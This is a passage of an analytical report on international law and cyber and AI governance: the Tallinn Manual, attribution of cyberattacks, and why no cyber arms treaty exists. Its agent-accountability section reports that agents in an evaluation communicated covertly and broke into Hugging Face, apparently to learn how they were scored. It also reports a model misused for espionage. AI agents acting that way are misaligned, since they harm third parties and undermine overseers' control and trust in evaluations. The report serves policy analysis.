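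Another objection is that experts may make law while claiming only to describe it. Boer (2019) questions what it means for a group of lawyers to state the law "right now", as the Tallinn experts set out to do in June 2012. When a rule predates computers, somebody has to decide how it applies to them, and the first detailed answer can shape later ones. Britain's 2018 speech shows this influence and its limit, since the government felt it had to address an argument that the Tallinn experts had made prominent but was free to reject their answer.

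The manual's defenders mainly reply that states had left a gap. In *On the Shelf, but Close at Hand*, Kubo Mačák describes cyberspace as underregulated and argues that initiatives from outside government have a critical role in developing the law that governs it. A legal adviser who has to assess an operation overnight will find an imperfect manual more useful than none. This justifies consulting the manual, but not treating a government's silence as agreement.

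ComplexDiscovery's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE Publish Cyber Law Handbook* describes a 176-page handbook that Mačák has since written with Talita Dias and Ágnes Kasper to help states develop their own legal positions. The CCDCOE, which sponsored the Tallinn Manual, helped produce the handbook, so it now also encourages states to publish views that may contradict those of the manual's experts.

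A restatement of existing law can also make new law seem unnecessary. Zhixiong Huang, a Chinese member of the 2017 Tallinn group, argued at the Singapore workshop that military AI needs a binding treaty because existing law leaves gaps in accountability, but conceded that divisions between the major military powers make such a treaty difficult to achieve. Paul Lie, a Singaporean defence ministry lawyer speaking personally, took the opposite view, that the law of armed conflict already applies and the difficulty is in interpreting it. A manual based on Lie's view can identify the gaps Huang described but cannot fill them.

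### Uses in weapons law

The Lieber Manual can draw on a large body of existing law of armed conflict. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, for example, requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined that treaty, though it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Yang points out that lawyers disagree about whether a review of an autonomous weapon should cover its software and training data as well as its hardware, and whether later versions need another review. A manual could set out the competing answers and show what each would require a weapons tester to do.

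It will also inherit disputes from Tallinn. Lawyers still disagree about when a cyber operation counts as an "attack" in war, which determines whether the rules protecting civilians from attacks apply. In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), Rain Liivoja describes a range of views:

- All the Tallinn experts accepted that an operation is an attack if its planners can reasonably expect it to injure people or damage objects.
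- Most of them counted a loss of function that requires new physical parts as damage.
- A minority also counted operations that disable a system without physical damage.
- Several states have more recently accepted that destroying or corrupting data can be enough in some circumstances.

Suppose an army corrupts the data behind an enemy bank's fraud-detection model, so that the model keeps running but misses many frauds. Nobody is injured and no equipment breaks, so this could count as an attack only under the broadest view. Ukraine recently adopted a position close to the Tallinn majority's, so the dispute continues more than a decade after the 2013 edition. Liivoja considers broad treaty reform unrealistic for now and expects the law to develop through military guidance, national legislation and governments' stated positions.

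The sovereignty dispute will also recur. At the Singapore workshop, Samuel White discussed data poisoning, in which someone alters training data so that a military system later misidentifies its targets. If a foreign agency does this in peacetime, before the system enters service, the rules on sovereignty, intervention and force give only partial guidance. A British lawyer and an African Union lawyer could disagree about whether the same operation broke the law.

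### Limits for civilian AI development

The Tallinn method works only where there are existing rules to restate. No worldwide treaty limits how a company trains a civilian AI model, or sets how much testing it must do or when it must withhold a model from the public, so experts who wrote numbered rules on these questions would be proposing policy.

A manual on AI could restate some general duties of governments. Due diligence, for instance, requires a state to act against serious harm to other states that originates in its territory, although governments dispute the duty's scope. Participants in the Estonian ministry's workshops described it as taking all feasible measures within the state's capacity. If a government knew that a company was about to release a model that would help criminals disable hospitals abroad, a manual could set out the arguments for a duty to intervene. It could not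 specify which test results should trigger that duty, because states have not agreed on such a standard.

A military manual can still affect companies that sell to armed forces, because those buyers can demand the test records their lawyers need for a weapons review. Other developers would have much less reason to follow one. Simon Chesterman, a law professor, told the Singapore workshop that those with the most influence over AI development often have the least incentive to accept restrictions. A commander who ignores legal advice and orders an unlawful attack risks prosecution for a war crime, but international law has no comparable penalty for an executive who approves a reckless training run.

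## Attribution: establishing who is responsible

Lawyers can apply the Tallinn rules to a cyber operation only after someone has identified who carried it out. Technical investigators link the operation to a group of hackers, lawyers decide whether a state is responsible for that group, and political leaders decide whether to accuse the state. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, warn against confusing these tasks. Publicly accusing a state does not entitle a government to take countermeasures unless a wrongful act is also legally attributable to that state.

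### How investigators trace an attack

Intruders leave files and log entries on the victim's computers, and traces on machines the victim does not control, such as an internet provider's. *‘Unpacking’ technical attribution and challenges for ensuring stability in cyberspace*, published on Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky, explains how investigators compare these traces across attacks. If the same unusual malware turns up in two networks, one group probably attacked both. Groups also tend to reuse servers, or to buy them from the same resellers and configure them the same way. Large groups may have a fixed routine, such as collecting the same information in the same order from every machine they break into.

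Investigators use these overlaps to sort attacks into clusters, with labels such as APT 41. A label identifies a pattern of attacks, but not the people behind them. The evidence can also mislead, because many attackers now use free, publicly available tools and some plant "false flags" that point to somebody else. Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, in *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, cite an attack tool that the US National Security Agency reportedly developed and that Russia, North Korea and Iran later used.

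The same paper adopts a distinction by the security scholar Herbert Lin between the machines behind an attack, the people operating them and the party ultimately responsible. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike worked through all three. He started with an intruder who used the name "cpyy" and followed registration records to a real person with an online photo album. Photos of military hats and buildings, in a folder called "office", then led him to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Some other security companies distrust this kind of research into online identities.

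### A matter of degree

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, retell the CrowdStrike case and find its evidence convincing. They object to the common view that investigators either solve an attack or fail to solve it. In their account, attribution reduces uncertainty by degrees, and investigators work on three layers:

| Layer | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | How did the intruders get in, and what did they do? | Malware, logs, servers |
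| Operational | What was the whole operation, and what kind of attacker could have run it? | Choice of targets, resources, timing, political context |
| Strategic | Who was responsible, and why? | The damage, likely motives, intelligence from other sources |

Attribution usually becomes less certain as it moves from technical evidence to strategic questions, such as who ordered an attack. American prosecutors, for example, found that one group's servers went quiet at night, at weekends and at lunchtime, Shanghai time. The logs can firmly establish that schedule. They are weaker evidence that the operators were in Shanghai, since other cities share its time zone, and they contain no evidence of who gave the orders.

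Other sources can fill some of the gaps in the digital evidence. In the late 1990s, intruders stole data from the US Defense Department, NASA and several universities. Investigators combined the digital evidence with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspected buildings, and attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Few companies could have done this, so Rid and Buchanan expect states with strong intelligence agencies to be best at attribution. Success also depends on the time available, the attacker's skill and how much effort a government thinks the damage justifies.

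Rid and Buchanan treat public communication as a separate step because outsiders judge the whole investigation by the small part they see. Publishing details lets other experts check the findings and helps other networks defend themselves. It can also disrupt the attackers. After the company Mandiant exposed a Chinese army unit in February 2013, the unit's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until almost 160 days after the report. But attackers also learn from published details how investigators caught them, and publication may expose an intelligence source.

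Rid and Buchanan's article draws on interviews with investigators and published company reports, so it covers classified work in less detail. Grindal and colleagues object that its diagram of the attribution process illustrates the article's ideas but is not a scientific model. The article still interested practitioners, and Rid and Buchanan briefed the US Defense Department and a Chinese military workshop in Beijing.

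### When a state answers for other people's acts

Identifying the hackers may not settle whether a state is legally responsible. The main rules come from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, and most lawyers regard the relevant ones as binding on all states:

| Who carried out the operation | Is the state responsible? |
|---|---|
| A military unit or intelligence agency | Yes, even if it exceeded its orders, provided it acted in an official capacity |
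| A company with legal authority to do government work, such as national cyber defence | Yes, when it uses that authority, even if it exceeds its instructions |
| Private hackers acting on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Yes, but not for acts that go beyond the instructions |
| Private hackers whom a state only funds, equips, shelters or encourages | No |
| Private hackers whose operation a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | Yes |

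Lawyers disagree most about "control". The International Court of Justice requires effective control, meaning the state controlled the specific operation from start to finish. For organised armed groups, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of overall control, which a state meets if it supports a group and helps plan its activities in general.

Suppose a government trains and pays a well-organised hacking group and helps plan its campaigns, but the group decides on its own to attack a hospital. The government did not have effective control of that attack, though it may have had overall control of the group. Chen and colleagues find that most courts and scholars still require effective control. They also doubt that requiring only overall control would solve the problem, because many hacker groups are too loosely organised for that test to apply.

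No rule fixes how much evidence a government needs before it responds outside a court. A common view is that stronger responses need stronger evidence. The report's two Chinese and two European authors disagreed about evidence that a government obtains illegally, for example by hacking the suspected state. The Chinese team thought governments should not base public accusations on it. The European team replied that the hacking would be a separate wrong and would not invalidate a correct attribution. The dispute matters in practice because breaking into a suspected state's network may be the best way to find out what that state did.

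### NotPetya

The NotPetya attack of 27 June 2017 shows how long these steps can take. Attackers hid malware in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes. The malware displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not recover the data, so its real purpose was apparently destruction. It spread far beyond Ukraine and disabled computers at companies including the Danish shipping firm Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The White House later estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

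Researchers found the source of the first infections within days. The Slovak security company ESET linked the malware to a group it had already connected with attacks on Ukraine's power grid. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia in early July, but its allies Britain and the United States did not accuse the Russian military until 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022) counts seven countries in the joint attribution. Britain said the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, which fits Rid and Buchanan's advice to state degrees of confidence. The governments published little of their evidence, and Russia denied responsibility.

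The White House called the attack "reckless" but did not say that it broke any rule of international law. The United States imposed sanctions in March 2018, and the European Union followed in July 2020. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in a case that also covered the attacks on Ukraine's power grid. A trial is unlikely, since Russia does not extradite its citizens.

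The attribution also led to an insurance dispute that the governments probably did not intend. Merck's insurers refused to pay a claim of about $1.4 billion, arguing that the attack was a hostile or warlike act by a state, which their policies excluded. New Jersey courts ruled for Merck because the exclusion did not cover this kind of cyberattack, and the parties later settled.

### American and Chinese views of public accusations

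The volume by Levite and colleagues, a joint project of the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, examines what such accusations achieve. According to its chapter on American policy, officials hope to change other governments' policies, discourage individual hackers, warn potential victims, rally allies and show which operations they consider unacceptable. The chapter reports that most American experts doubt that shame alone will change a government's policy, because the benefits of hacking outweigh the embarrassment.

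An accusation may not imply that the accused broke the law. After the theft of millions of American government personnel records in 2015, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, named China as the leading suspect. He added that the United States would have done the same if it could.

Fan Yang, a lawyer at Xiamen University, argues in the same volume that governments make accusations with too little evidence. He thinks this provokes resentment in the states accused most often and may lead to retaliation against the wrong state. He cites a study covering 2015–2020 in which the five most frequent accusers were the United States and its four closest intelligence allies. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea accounted for 75 per cent of the state-sponsored operations. These figures cannot show whether those four countries attack more often or whether the accusers look harder for their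 attacks.

Fan Yang proposes that a government should have to consult the accused state confidentially, within a time limit, before accusing it publicly. The government should then publish enough evidence for others to check the accusation, and may be held responsible if it is false. This would make mistakes less likely, but a guilty government could use the consultation to hide evidence. American officials also have a reason to resist the evidence requirement, since publication can reveal how their agencies gather intelligence.

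Another chapter suggests a precedent for private consultation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to avoid dangerous manoeuvres between their ships and aircraft, and to discuss incidents through naval attachés and at annual meetings. Governments have no common standard of evidence for cyberattacks. The Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* (2026) describes a workshop in Geneva where participants were still debating whether such a standard was feasible. Panellists there thought the effect of public accusations on behaviour was unclear and might be waning.

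### Proposals for an independent body

If people distrust accusations because governments make them, an independent body might be more convincing. Eichensehr compares three proposals, from the Atlantic Council, Microsoft and RAND, in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*. The RAND proposal comes from *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study Microsoft paid for. Droz and Stauffacher suggested a looser network in *Trust and Attribution in Cyberspace* (2018).

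| Proposal | Who would take part | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, 2014 | States | Attribute attacks and settle the resulting disputes |
| Microsoft, 2016 | Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society | Attribute attacks, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Davis and colleagues, 2017 | Experts from companies, universities and research organisations, but no governments | Investigate and publish, without any power to punish |
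| Droz and Stauffacher, 2018 | Independent organisations that already attribute attacks | Review one another's findings |

RAND's consortium would have 20 to 40 expert members. It would act only at a victim's request and could choose its cases, as the US Supreme Court does. A small team would study the victim's data while other members tested its conclusions. The consortium would then publish its evidence, its level of confidence and any dissenting opinions.

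This proposal borrowed openly from internet governance. Davis and colleagues considered ICANN and the IETF as models and adopted the idea that experts from different sectors can work together. They rejected the two bodies' open membership because an investigation needs a small, stable team. Grindal and colleagues, who include the ICANN scholar Milton Mueller, also present their knowledge of domain name institutions as directly relevant to designing an attribution body.

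Nobody founded any of the three bodies that Eichensehr compares. States with strong intelligence agencies could already attribute attacks and choose which ones to publicise, so they had little to gain from a body that might investigate their own operations. But a body without governments would lack the intelligence it needed for some of the hardest cases, as Davis and colleagues admitted. Eichensehr adds that any new organisation would need time to build its abilities and credibility, and support from parties whose interests sometimes differ.

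Companies were also already doing much of the attribution. Grindal and colleagues examined 82 publicly known incidents from 2016 to early 2018 and found that somebody had publicly attributed 70 of them. Companies and news media made 48 of these attributions without any government involvement. Eichensehr sees advantages in this lack of coordination, because independent attributors can check one another and none has to wait for the slowest. After hackers broke into the US Democratic National Committee, CrowdStrike blamed Russia in June 2016, other companies soon agreed, and the US government confirmed the finding in October. Companies are not fully independent, though, because they also use such reports as advertising and sometimes rely on information from governments.

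### Who misused an AI model

Companies that provide AI models now also attribute cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reported that a group had used the company's Claude model against about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

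A model provider has evidence that older investigations usually lacked. It can read the attacker's instructions in its logs, whereas a victim has to infer them from leftover files. It can also see that one customer is attacking several organisations that have no contact with each other. Logs are less useful for identifying who is ultimately responsible, because an attacker can register under a false name or use a stolen account. An attacker who downloads an open model and runs it privately leaves no provider logs.

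Outsiders could not check Anthropic's conclusion because Anthropic did not include in its report the technical indicators that security companies usually publish, such as server addresses, or explain what connected the accounts to the Chinese state. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of indicators. Anthropic also had to correct an early statement that exaggerated the speed of the attack. Mandiant had released more than 3,000 indicators with its 2013 report, but one critic still argued that it had not ruled out other culprits.

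These criticisms do not show that Anthropic named the wrong state. The company said it had informed affected organisations and the authorities, who could compare its findings with their own records. But Anthropic was both the investigator and the main source of evidence, and the report drew attention to its detection work and its product's abilities. Anthropic could have made the attribution more credible, without publishing its logs, by letting an outside expert examine them.

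Anthropic gave the group a label and stated its confidence in the attribution, as is customary in the security industry. Its report resembles Rid and Buchanan's layers of attribution but cites no scholarship on the subject, so the resemblance doesn't establish that their work influenced it.

### Who answers for an agent's act

When an AI agent does something nobody asked it to do, logs may show which agent acted but not whether its developer, the business that deployed it or its user should be held responsible for the result.

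Several researchers have proposed identifiers for agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) combines them with activity logs and real-time monitoring. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) would give an identifier to each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, much as each aircraft has its own registration. After an incident, an investigator could use the identifier to find out which system was involved and whom to contact. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) also discusses ways of linking an agent's actions to a person or company, and compares such tools with HTTPS. These proposals draw explicitly on aircraft registration and internet engineering, but their resemblance to research on cyber attribution does not show that they came from it.

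An AI agent's identifier works only if somebody attaches it and others check it. A criminal would leave it off. Websites could respond by refusing agents without one, much as browser warnings pushed websites towards HTTPS, but requiring identifiers would also make it easier to track what people do through their agents.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

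These findings depended on access to the agents' records. OpenAI ran the agents, so an outside investigator needed its cooperation to get them. An investigator with access only to Hugging Face's servers could have traced the intrusion, but would have had much less evidence of motive. Even recorded reasoning is imperfect evidence, because it may not reflect what caused an agent's behaviour.

Knowing what the agents did has not settled who is responsible. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The state's argument concerns the company's precautions, so a court might not need to decide which of the 700 agents did what. Identifiers would help establish what each agent did, but not whether the company's precautions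 were adequate.

The problem would be harder if the agents belonged to a government. A state is responsible for a military unit that exceeds its orders, but not for private hackers who exceed their instructions. The state would therefore be responsible for an attack that no officer planned if lawyers treat an agent as part of the unit's equipment, but it might escape responsibility if they compare the agent to a hired hacker. The comparison with equipment seems stronger, since an agent is not a legal person. Chen and colleagues say only that automated systems can obscure the human involvement on which state responsibility traditionally depends.

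### Who declares a breach of an AI agreement

An agreement between states also needs a way to decide whether a party has broken it. The UN cyber norms have none, so each government makes its own accusations.

A treaty on AI could include an attribution procedure from the start. Davis and colleagues decided against copying the IAEA and the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban, partly because both depend on treaties and cyberspace had no equivalent treaty. At the IAEA, inspectors report what they find and a board of member governments decides whether a country has broken its obligations. This arrangement separates the technical finding from the political verdict, but the verdict still depends on governments with interests of their own.

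*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whether countries enforce agreed AI standards. Other countries could then refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries. The proposal is explicitly modelled on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and financial crime. It also resembles the proposed cyber attribution bodies, though there is no documented borrowing from them.

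Attribution would be easier in some ways under an AI agreement than under the cyber norms. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so there would be fewer suspects, and inspectors might be able to monitor their chips. But a cyberattack usually has a victim who eventually notices something wrong. A country that secretly trained a forbidden model might harm nobody at first, leaving no damaged computer to examine. RAND's consortium, which waits for a victim to ask for help, could not start an investigation in such a case.

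The first sign of a breach might instead come from a spy or a whistleblower whom the accusing government wants to protect. That government would then have to choose, as in cyberspace, between exposing its source and asking others to trust it. Trust would be especially scarce if the accuser and the accused were the United States and China. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to create in September 2026 would let one of them raise a suspicion privately. It resembles Fan Yang's proposal and the 1972 naval agreement, though nothing shows that the negotiators had either in mind. Such a channel can clear up a misunderstanding, but if the accused government denied the breach, each government would still decide for itself whether one had occurred.

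## Why no treaty limits cyber weapons

No treaty specifically limits the malware that states may develop, keep or use, although Russia raised the idea of a ban at the United Nations in 1998. Many experts think this is because governments cannot verify one another's stocks of secret code. Others think the most capable governments never wanted limits. Better monitoring could make a treaty possible if verification is the main obstacle, but it would change little if those governments don't want one.

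### Russia's proposals from 1998 to 2015

In *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative*, Russia's ambassador to the UN, Lavrov (1998), forwarded a warning from Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov that the destructive effect of "information weapons" might be comparable to that of weapons of mass destruction. In an attached draft resolution, Russia asked states whether they should create legal regimes to prohibit the development, production or use of the most dangerous types.

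Russia dropped this question within six weeks. In its revised draft, the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1998), it asked only about "international principles" for protecting networks and fighting crime and terrorism. The Assembly adopted that version without a vote in December. The drafts do not show whether Russia lost an argument over the ban or gave it up to win consensus.

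Russia's idea of the threat also covered more than malware. McKune (2015), in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*, traces it to a list of threats that Russia sent the UN in 1999, which included using information to undermine other states' political and social systems. Russia and China developed the idea in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body that signed its own agreement on information security in 2009.

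Two years later the ambassadors of China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary code of conduct for all states. *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives* (Li, Churkin and colleagues, 2011) contains the text. States would pledge not to "proliferate information weapons or related technologies". They would also pledge to curb information that incited secessionism or undermined other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". People's freedom to seek and share information would depend on national law.

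The sponsors, joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, submitted a revised code in 2015 that no longer mentioned information weapons. It also replaced the reference to national law with one to the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. McKune found that the new wording emphasized the restrictions the treaty allows and left out the right to privacy.

### The Western objection

Britain explained its opposition to a treaty in a submission published in the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2013). It preferred the term "cybersecurity" and feared that governments which saw information itself as a threat would use the term "information security" to justify new limits on free expression.

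Cuba's reply in the same collection suggests that the fear was reasonable. Cuba complained that American radio and television illegally broadcast 2,400 hours of programmes a week, and said it was unlawful to use information to subvert another state's internal order. A treaty written in those terms could have covered a radio programme as well as an attack on a power station.

But this objection concerned the scope of Russia's proposals, and Western governments could have proposed a narrower treaty on attacks against infrastructure. They offered voluntary norms instead. Britain argued that any comprehensive agreement would first need years, possibly decades, of work on shared understandings. The United States considered existing law sufficient, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

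### Borghard and Lonergan's four obstacles

The best-known technical explanation is *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* by Borghard and Lonergan (2018), both then research fellows at the US Army's cyber institute at West Point. It identifies four obstacles.

States cannot compare their cyber capabilities. Negotiators can count warheads or weigh a nerve agent, then agree on amounts that leave neither side at a disadvantage. They learn much less by counting malicious programs, because a state can recreate a program after destroying it and many programs work only against one system. Suppose two countries each have 100 programs and agree to keep 50. If one country's 50 open old office computers and the other's 50 include one that can shut down a national grid, the countries are not equally strong. Borghard and Lonergan think hackers' skill is easier to judge, but a treaty could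 hardly cap it.

A treaty on cyber weapons might also be out of date as soon as governments signed it, because new hacking methods can appear without warning. New nuclear weapons, by contrast, took years to develop, and rivals could often watch the work, which left time to adjust an agreement.

Cheating would also be hard to detect. People can write malware almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, and what they learned there would help them attack those networks later. Governments used satellites to photograph each other's missile sites, but to monitor each other's networks without inspectors, they would have to break in. A government that discovers the intrusion cannot tell whether its purpose is to check compliance, steal secrets or prepare an attack, and it may retaliate.

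The last obstacle is enforcement. A state that discovers a violation has to identify the culprit, persuade the other parties and choose a proportionate response, perhaps long after the event. Economic or military punishment may look excessive if the violation damaged only data.

Borghard and Lonergan recommend confidence-building measures, which make states' intentions clearer without limiting their weapons. Their longer article in Strategic Studies Quarterly (2018) uses the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 as its benchmark. Under the act, 35 states agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops near their borders. Such notice is hard to adapt to cyber forces because they can prepare an attack with few visible signs. Hotlines are easier to adapt, and President Obama used one during the 2016 American election campaign to tell President Putin that the laws of armed conflict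 applied in cyberspace, but it is unclear whether the message had any effect.

### Why inspection fails

Malware is harder to inspect than a missile at every stage:

| Inspector's task | Missile | Malicious program |
|---|---|---|
| Find it | Satellites can photograph silos and launchers | It fits on a memory stick |
| Count it | Each missile is a separate object | The owner can make unlimited copies |
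| Examine it | It still works after the inspection | It may become useless once the other side knows which flaw it exploits |
| Establish its purpose | It has few civilian uses | Security testers may use the same program |
| Confirm its destruction | Inspectors can watch workers cut it up | Nobody can prove that no copy remains |

Inspecting cyber weapons would give countries a reason to cheat. If inspectors see a program that could break into their own country's power stations, they learn which flaw it uses. Their engineers then repair the flaw, and the country that complied loses its weapon. A country that expects this will show inspectors only its weaker programs.

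A cyber tool's purpose is difficult to establish because attackers and defenders use the same tools. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program made for red teaming, is also popular with criminals. An inspector who found it on a military computer would learn little about how the military meant to use it.

### The Wassenaar rule on intrusion software

Governments ran into this problem when they tried to control exports. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 states, including the United States and Russia, on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. In December 2013 its members added tools for "intrusion software" to the list, after reports that companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

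The members defined intrusion software as software that evades detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that extracts data or makes the computer follow outside instructions. They required licences for the systems that create, deliver or operate such software, and for the technology used to develop it.

Code that a researcher writes to prove a flaw exists can do all these things. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, researchers and security companies objected that they might need a licence to explain a flaw to a colleague abroad. That year, HP pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Japan because it was uncertain about the export rules. Researchers at the contest demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them. The department withdrew its proposal. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology that people share to disclose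 a flaw or respond to an incident. An American rule took effect in March 2022.

The episode confirms that a definition based on what a program does will cover defenders too, and it shows that governments can fix such a definition, though this took them four years. The fixed definition depends on why someone shares the technology. A licensing office can investigate that when the exporter is a company subject to its country's laws. But a rival army could claim that everything it owned was for defense, and a foreign inspector could not easily disprove it.

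### Maurer's reply from nuclear history

In *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (The National Interest, 2018), the historian John Maurer argues that nuclear arms control looked as hopeless in the 1940s as cyber arms control does to sceptics today. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control uranium from the mine onwards, because nothing less seemed able to prevent secret cheating. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections and the plan failed.

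Monitoring then improved over several decades. In 1958 American and Soviet scientists concluded that seismic sensors could detect underground explosions and show inspectors where to look. The American government did not yet consider the sensors good enough, so the 1963 treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, where the United States was confident of detecting them. Better seismology, exchanges of geological data and the growing acceptance of inspections led to a 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, though it has still not entered into force. Reconnaissance satellites also took years to build, and governments needed new agencies to run them and interpret the pictures.

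Maurer shows that a verification problem that looks permanent can later be solved. That doesn't mean the problem of verifying limits on cyber weapons will be, because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground even if the country responsible wants to hide it, while a stored program gives off no signal. The 1963 treaty is a more useful precedent than the technology that came afterwards, because its negotiators banned the tests they could detect and left the rest for later.

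### A ban on use instead of possession

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni applied similar reasoning to cyberspace in 2018, when she argued for an international cyberwar convention. She accepted that monitoring stocks of cyber weapons would be close to impossible, so her convention would instead prohibit certain uses, such as attacking civilian targets or being the first to use a cyber weapon. The parties would not have to search networks for hidden programs, but they would need to establish who was responsible after an attack.

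Regulating how cyber tools are used, instead of the tools themselves, would remove much of Borghard and Lonergan's case. Countries need not have equal arsenals to accept a ban on attacking hospitals, and such a ban can outlast the technology of its time, as the ban on poison gas in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 did. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also proposed a joint body to attribute attacks. She modelled it on the monitoring system for the 1996 test ban, whose 337 planned facilities supply data that most countries could not collect alone. Members under attack could receive emergency help, which would give weaker states a reason to join. Helene Pleil and colleagues, who interviewed experts, also suggested regulating use, according to Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach*.

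The proposal still depends on attribution, and on governments accepting the result. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that strict rules and inspections can control dual-use technology, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining it in 2013. A joint UN investigation blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation's mandate in 2017, but the convention's members voted the next year to set up another investigating team. International investigations can therefore identify a violator and continue despite political opposition, but a powerful ally can still protect the violator from punishment.

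### Unable or unwilling

Borghard and Lonergan describe obstacles that governments would face if they wanted a treaty, but there is evidence that the leading cyber powers did not want one. In August 1999, more than 60 people from over 40 countries met in Geneva to discuss Russia's resolution. UNIDIR's summary of the meeting, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1999), concluded that existing approaches to arms control were unlikely to work. It also recorded that a few major powers resisted constraints because they had built up cyber capabilities and wanted to keep the freedom to use them. States that felt vulnerable wanted multilateral limits.

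Borghard and Lonergan write in Strategic Studies Quarterly that policymakers are "loath to support self-imposed limits" while technology and rivals' intentions are so uncertain. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that the opposition of powerful states, most of them Western, may be the main barrier to a treaty. She thinks the United States was protecting a temporary lead that it should have used to shape the rules. A paper from the Wilson Center in Washington likewise argues that negotiated limits with Russia would serve American interests by reducing both the threat and the cost of defending against it.

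The history of biological weapons helps to separate states' inability to verify a ban from their unwillingness to accept one. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons and has no inspection system. President Nixon had already given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them, so the United States could accept the convention. States can therefore agree to a ban they can't verify if the leading powers don't value the weapon. But the lack of verification can still undermine the treaty later, as it did when the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

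Governments value cyber operations highly and constantly use them to spy and sabotage. The difficulty of verification is a good explanation for why no treaty bans possessing cyber weapons. It explains less well why no treaty bans particular uses, since states accepted nearly the same restrictions as voluntary norms in 2015. Governments' unwillingness to be bound probably matters more there, although a government that expects its rivals to cheat undetected also has less reason to want a treaty. This unwillingness extended beyond Western governments. Russia proposed limits while building its own capabilities, and the texts it sponsored included no way to check compliance.

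### The treaties against cybercrime

States have agreed on binding rules for cybercrime. Britain promoted the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime in the same 2013 submission that rejected treaties on state conduct. Members must criminalise acts such as illegal access and computer fraud, give their police powers to preserve electronic evidence, and help one another's investigations. About 80 countries have joined.

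The Budapest Convention also requires members to punish people who make or sell programs designed mainly for criminal hacking, if they intend them for that purpose. It exempts authorised security testing, whereas the Wassenaar members had to add protection for researchers later. A criminal court can use messages, payments and witnesses to judge what a defendant intended, but an arms inspector usually has only the program.

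Russia never joined the Budapest Convention, partly because it objected to a clause that lets foreign police obtain some data without asking the government of the country where it is stored. In 2019 it persuaded the UN General Assembly, by 79 votes to 60, to start work on a global alternative. Russia's draft would have criminalised extremism and incitement to subversive activity, which revived the dispute over "information security". Negotiators left these offences out of the convention the Assembly adopted in December 2024, though it covers sexual images of children and intimate images shared without consent. Human rights groups still object that it lets governments request electronic evidence from abroad for any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

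Both conventions require governments to act against private criminals, which most governments want to do anyway. Members can check much of a country's compliance by reading its laws and seeing whether its police answer requests. Neither requires an army or intelligence agency to give up a capability. The Budapest Convention covers acts committed "without right", and its official commentary excludes lawful government activity from the offences. A state can therefore prosecute private hackers who break into a foreign ministry and still have its own officers break into one.

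## Whether AI agreements can be verified

Governments have never found a safe way to inspect one another's malware, which is one reason no treaty bans it. Some scholars expect limits on AI to fail for the same reason. Others think AI is different because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which are much harder to hide than code.

### The argument from software

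The pessimistic argument has three premises:

1. AI is software.
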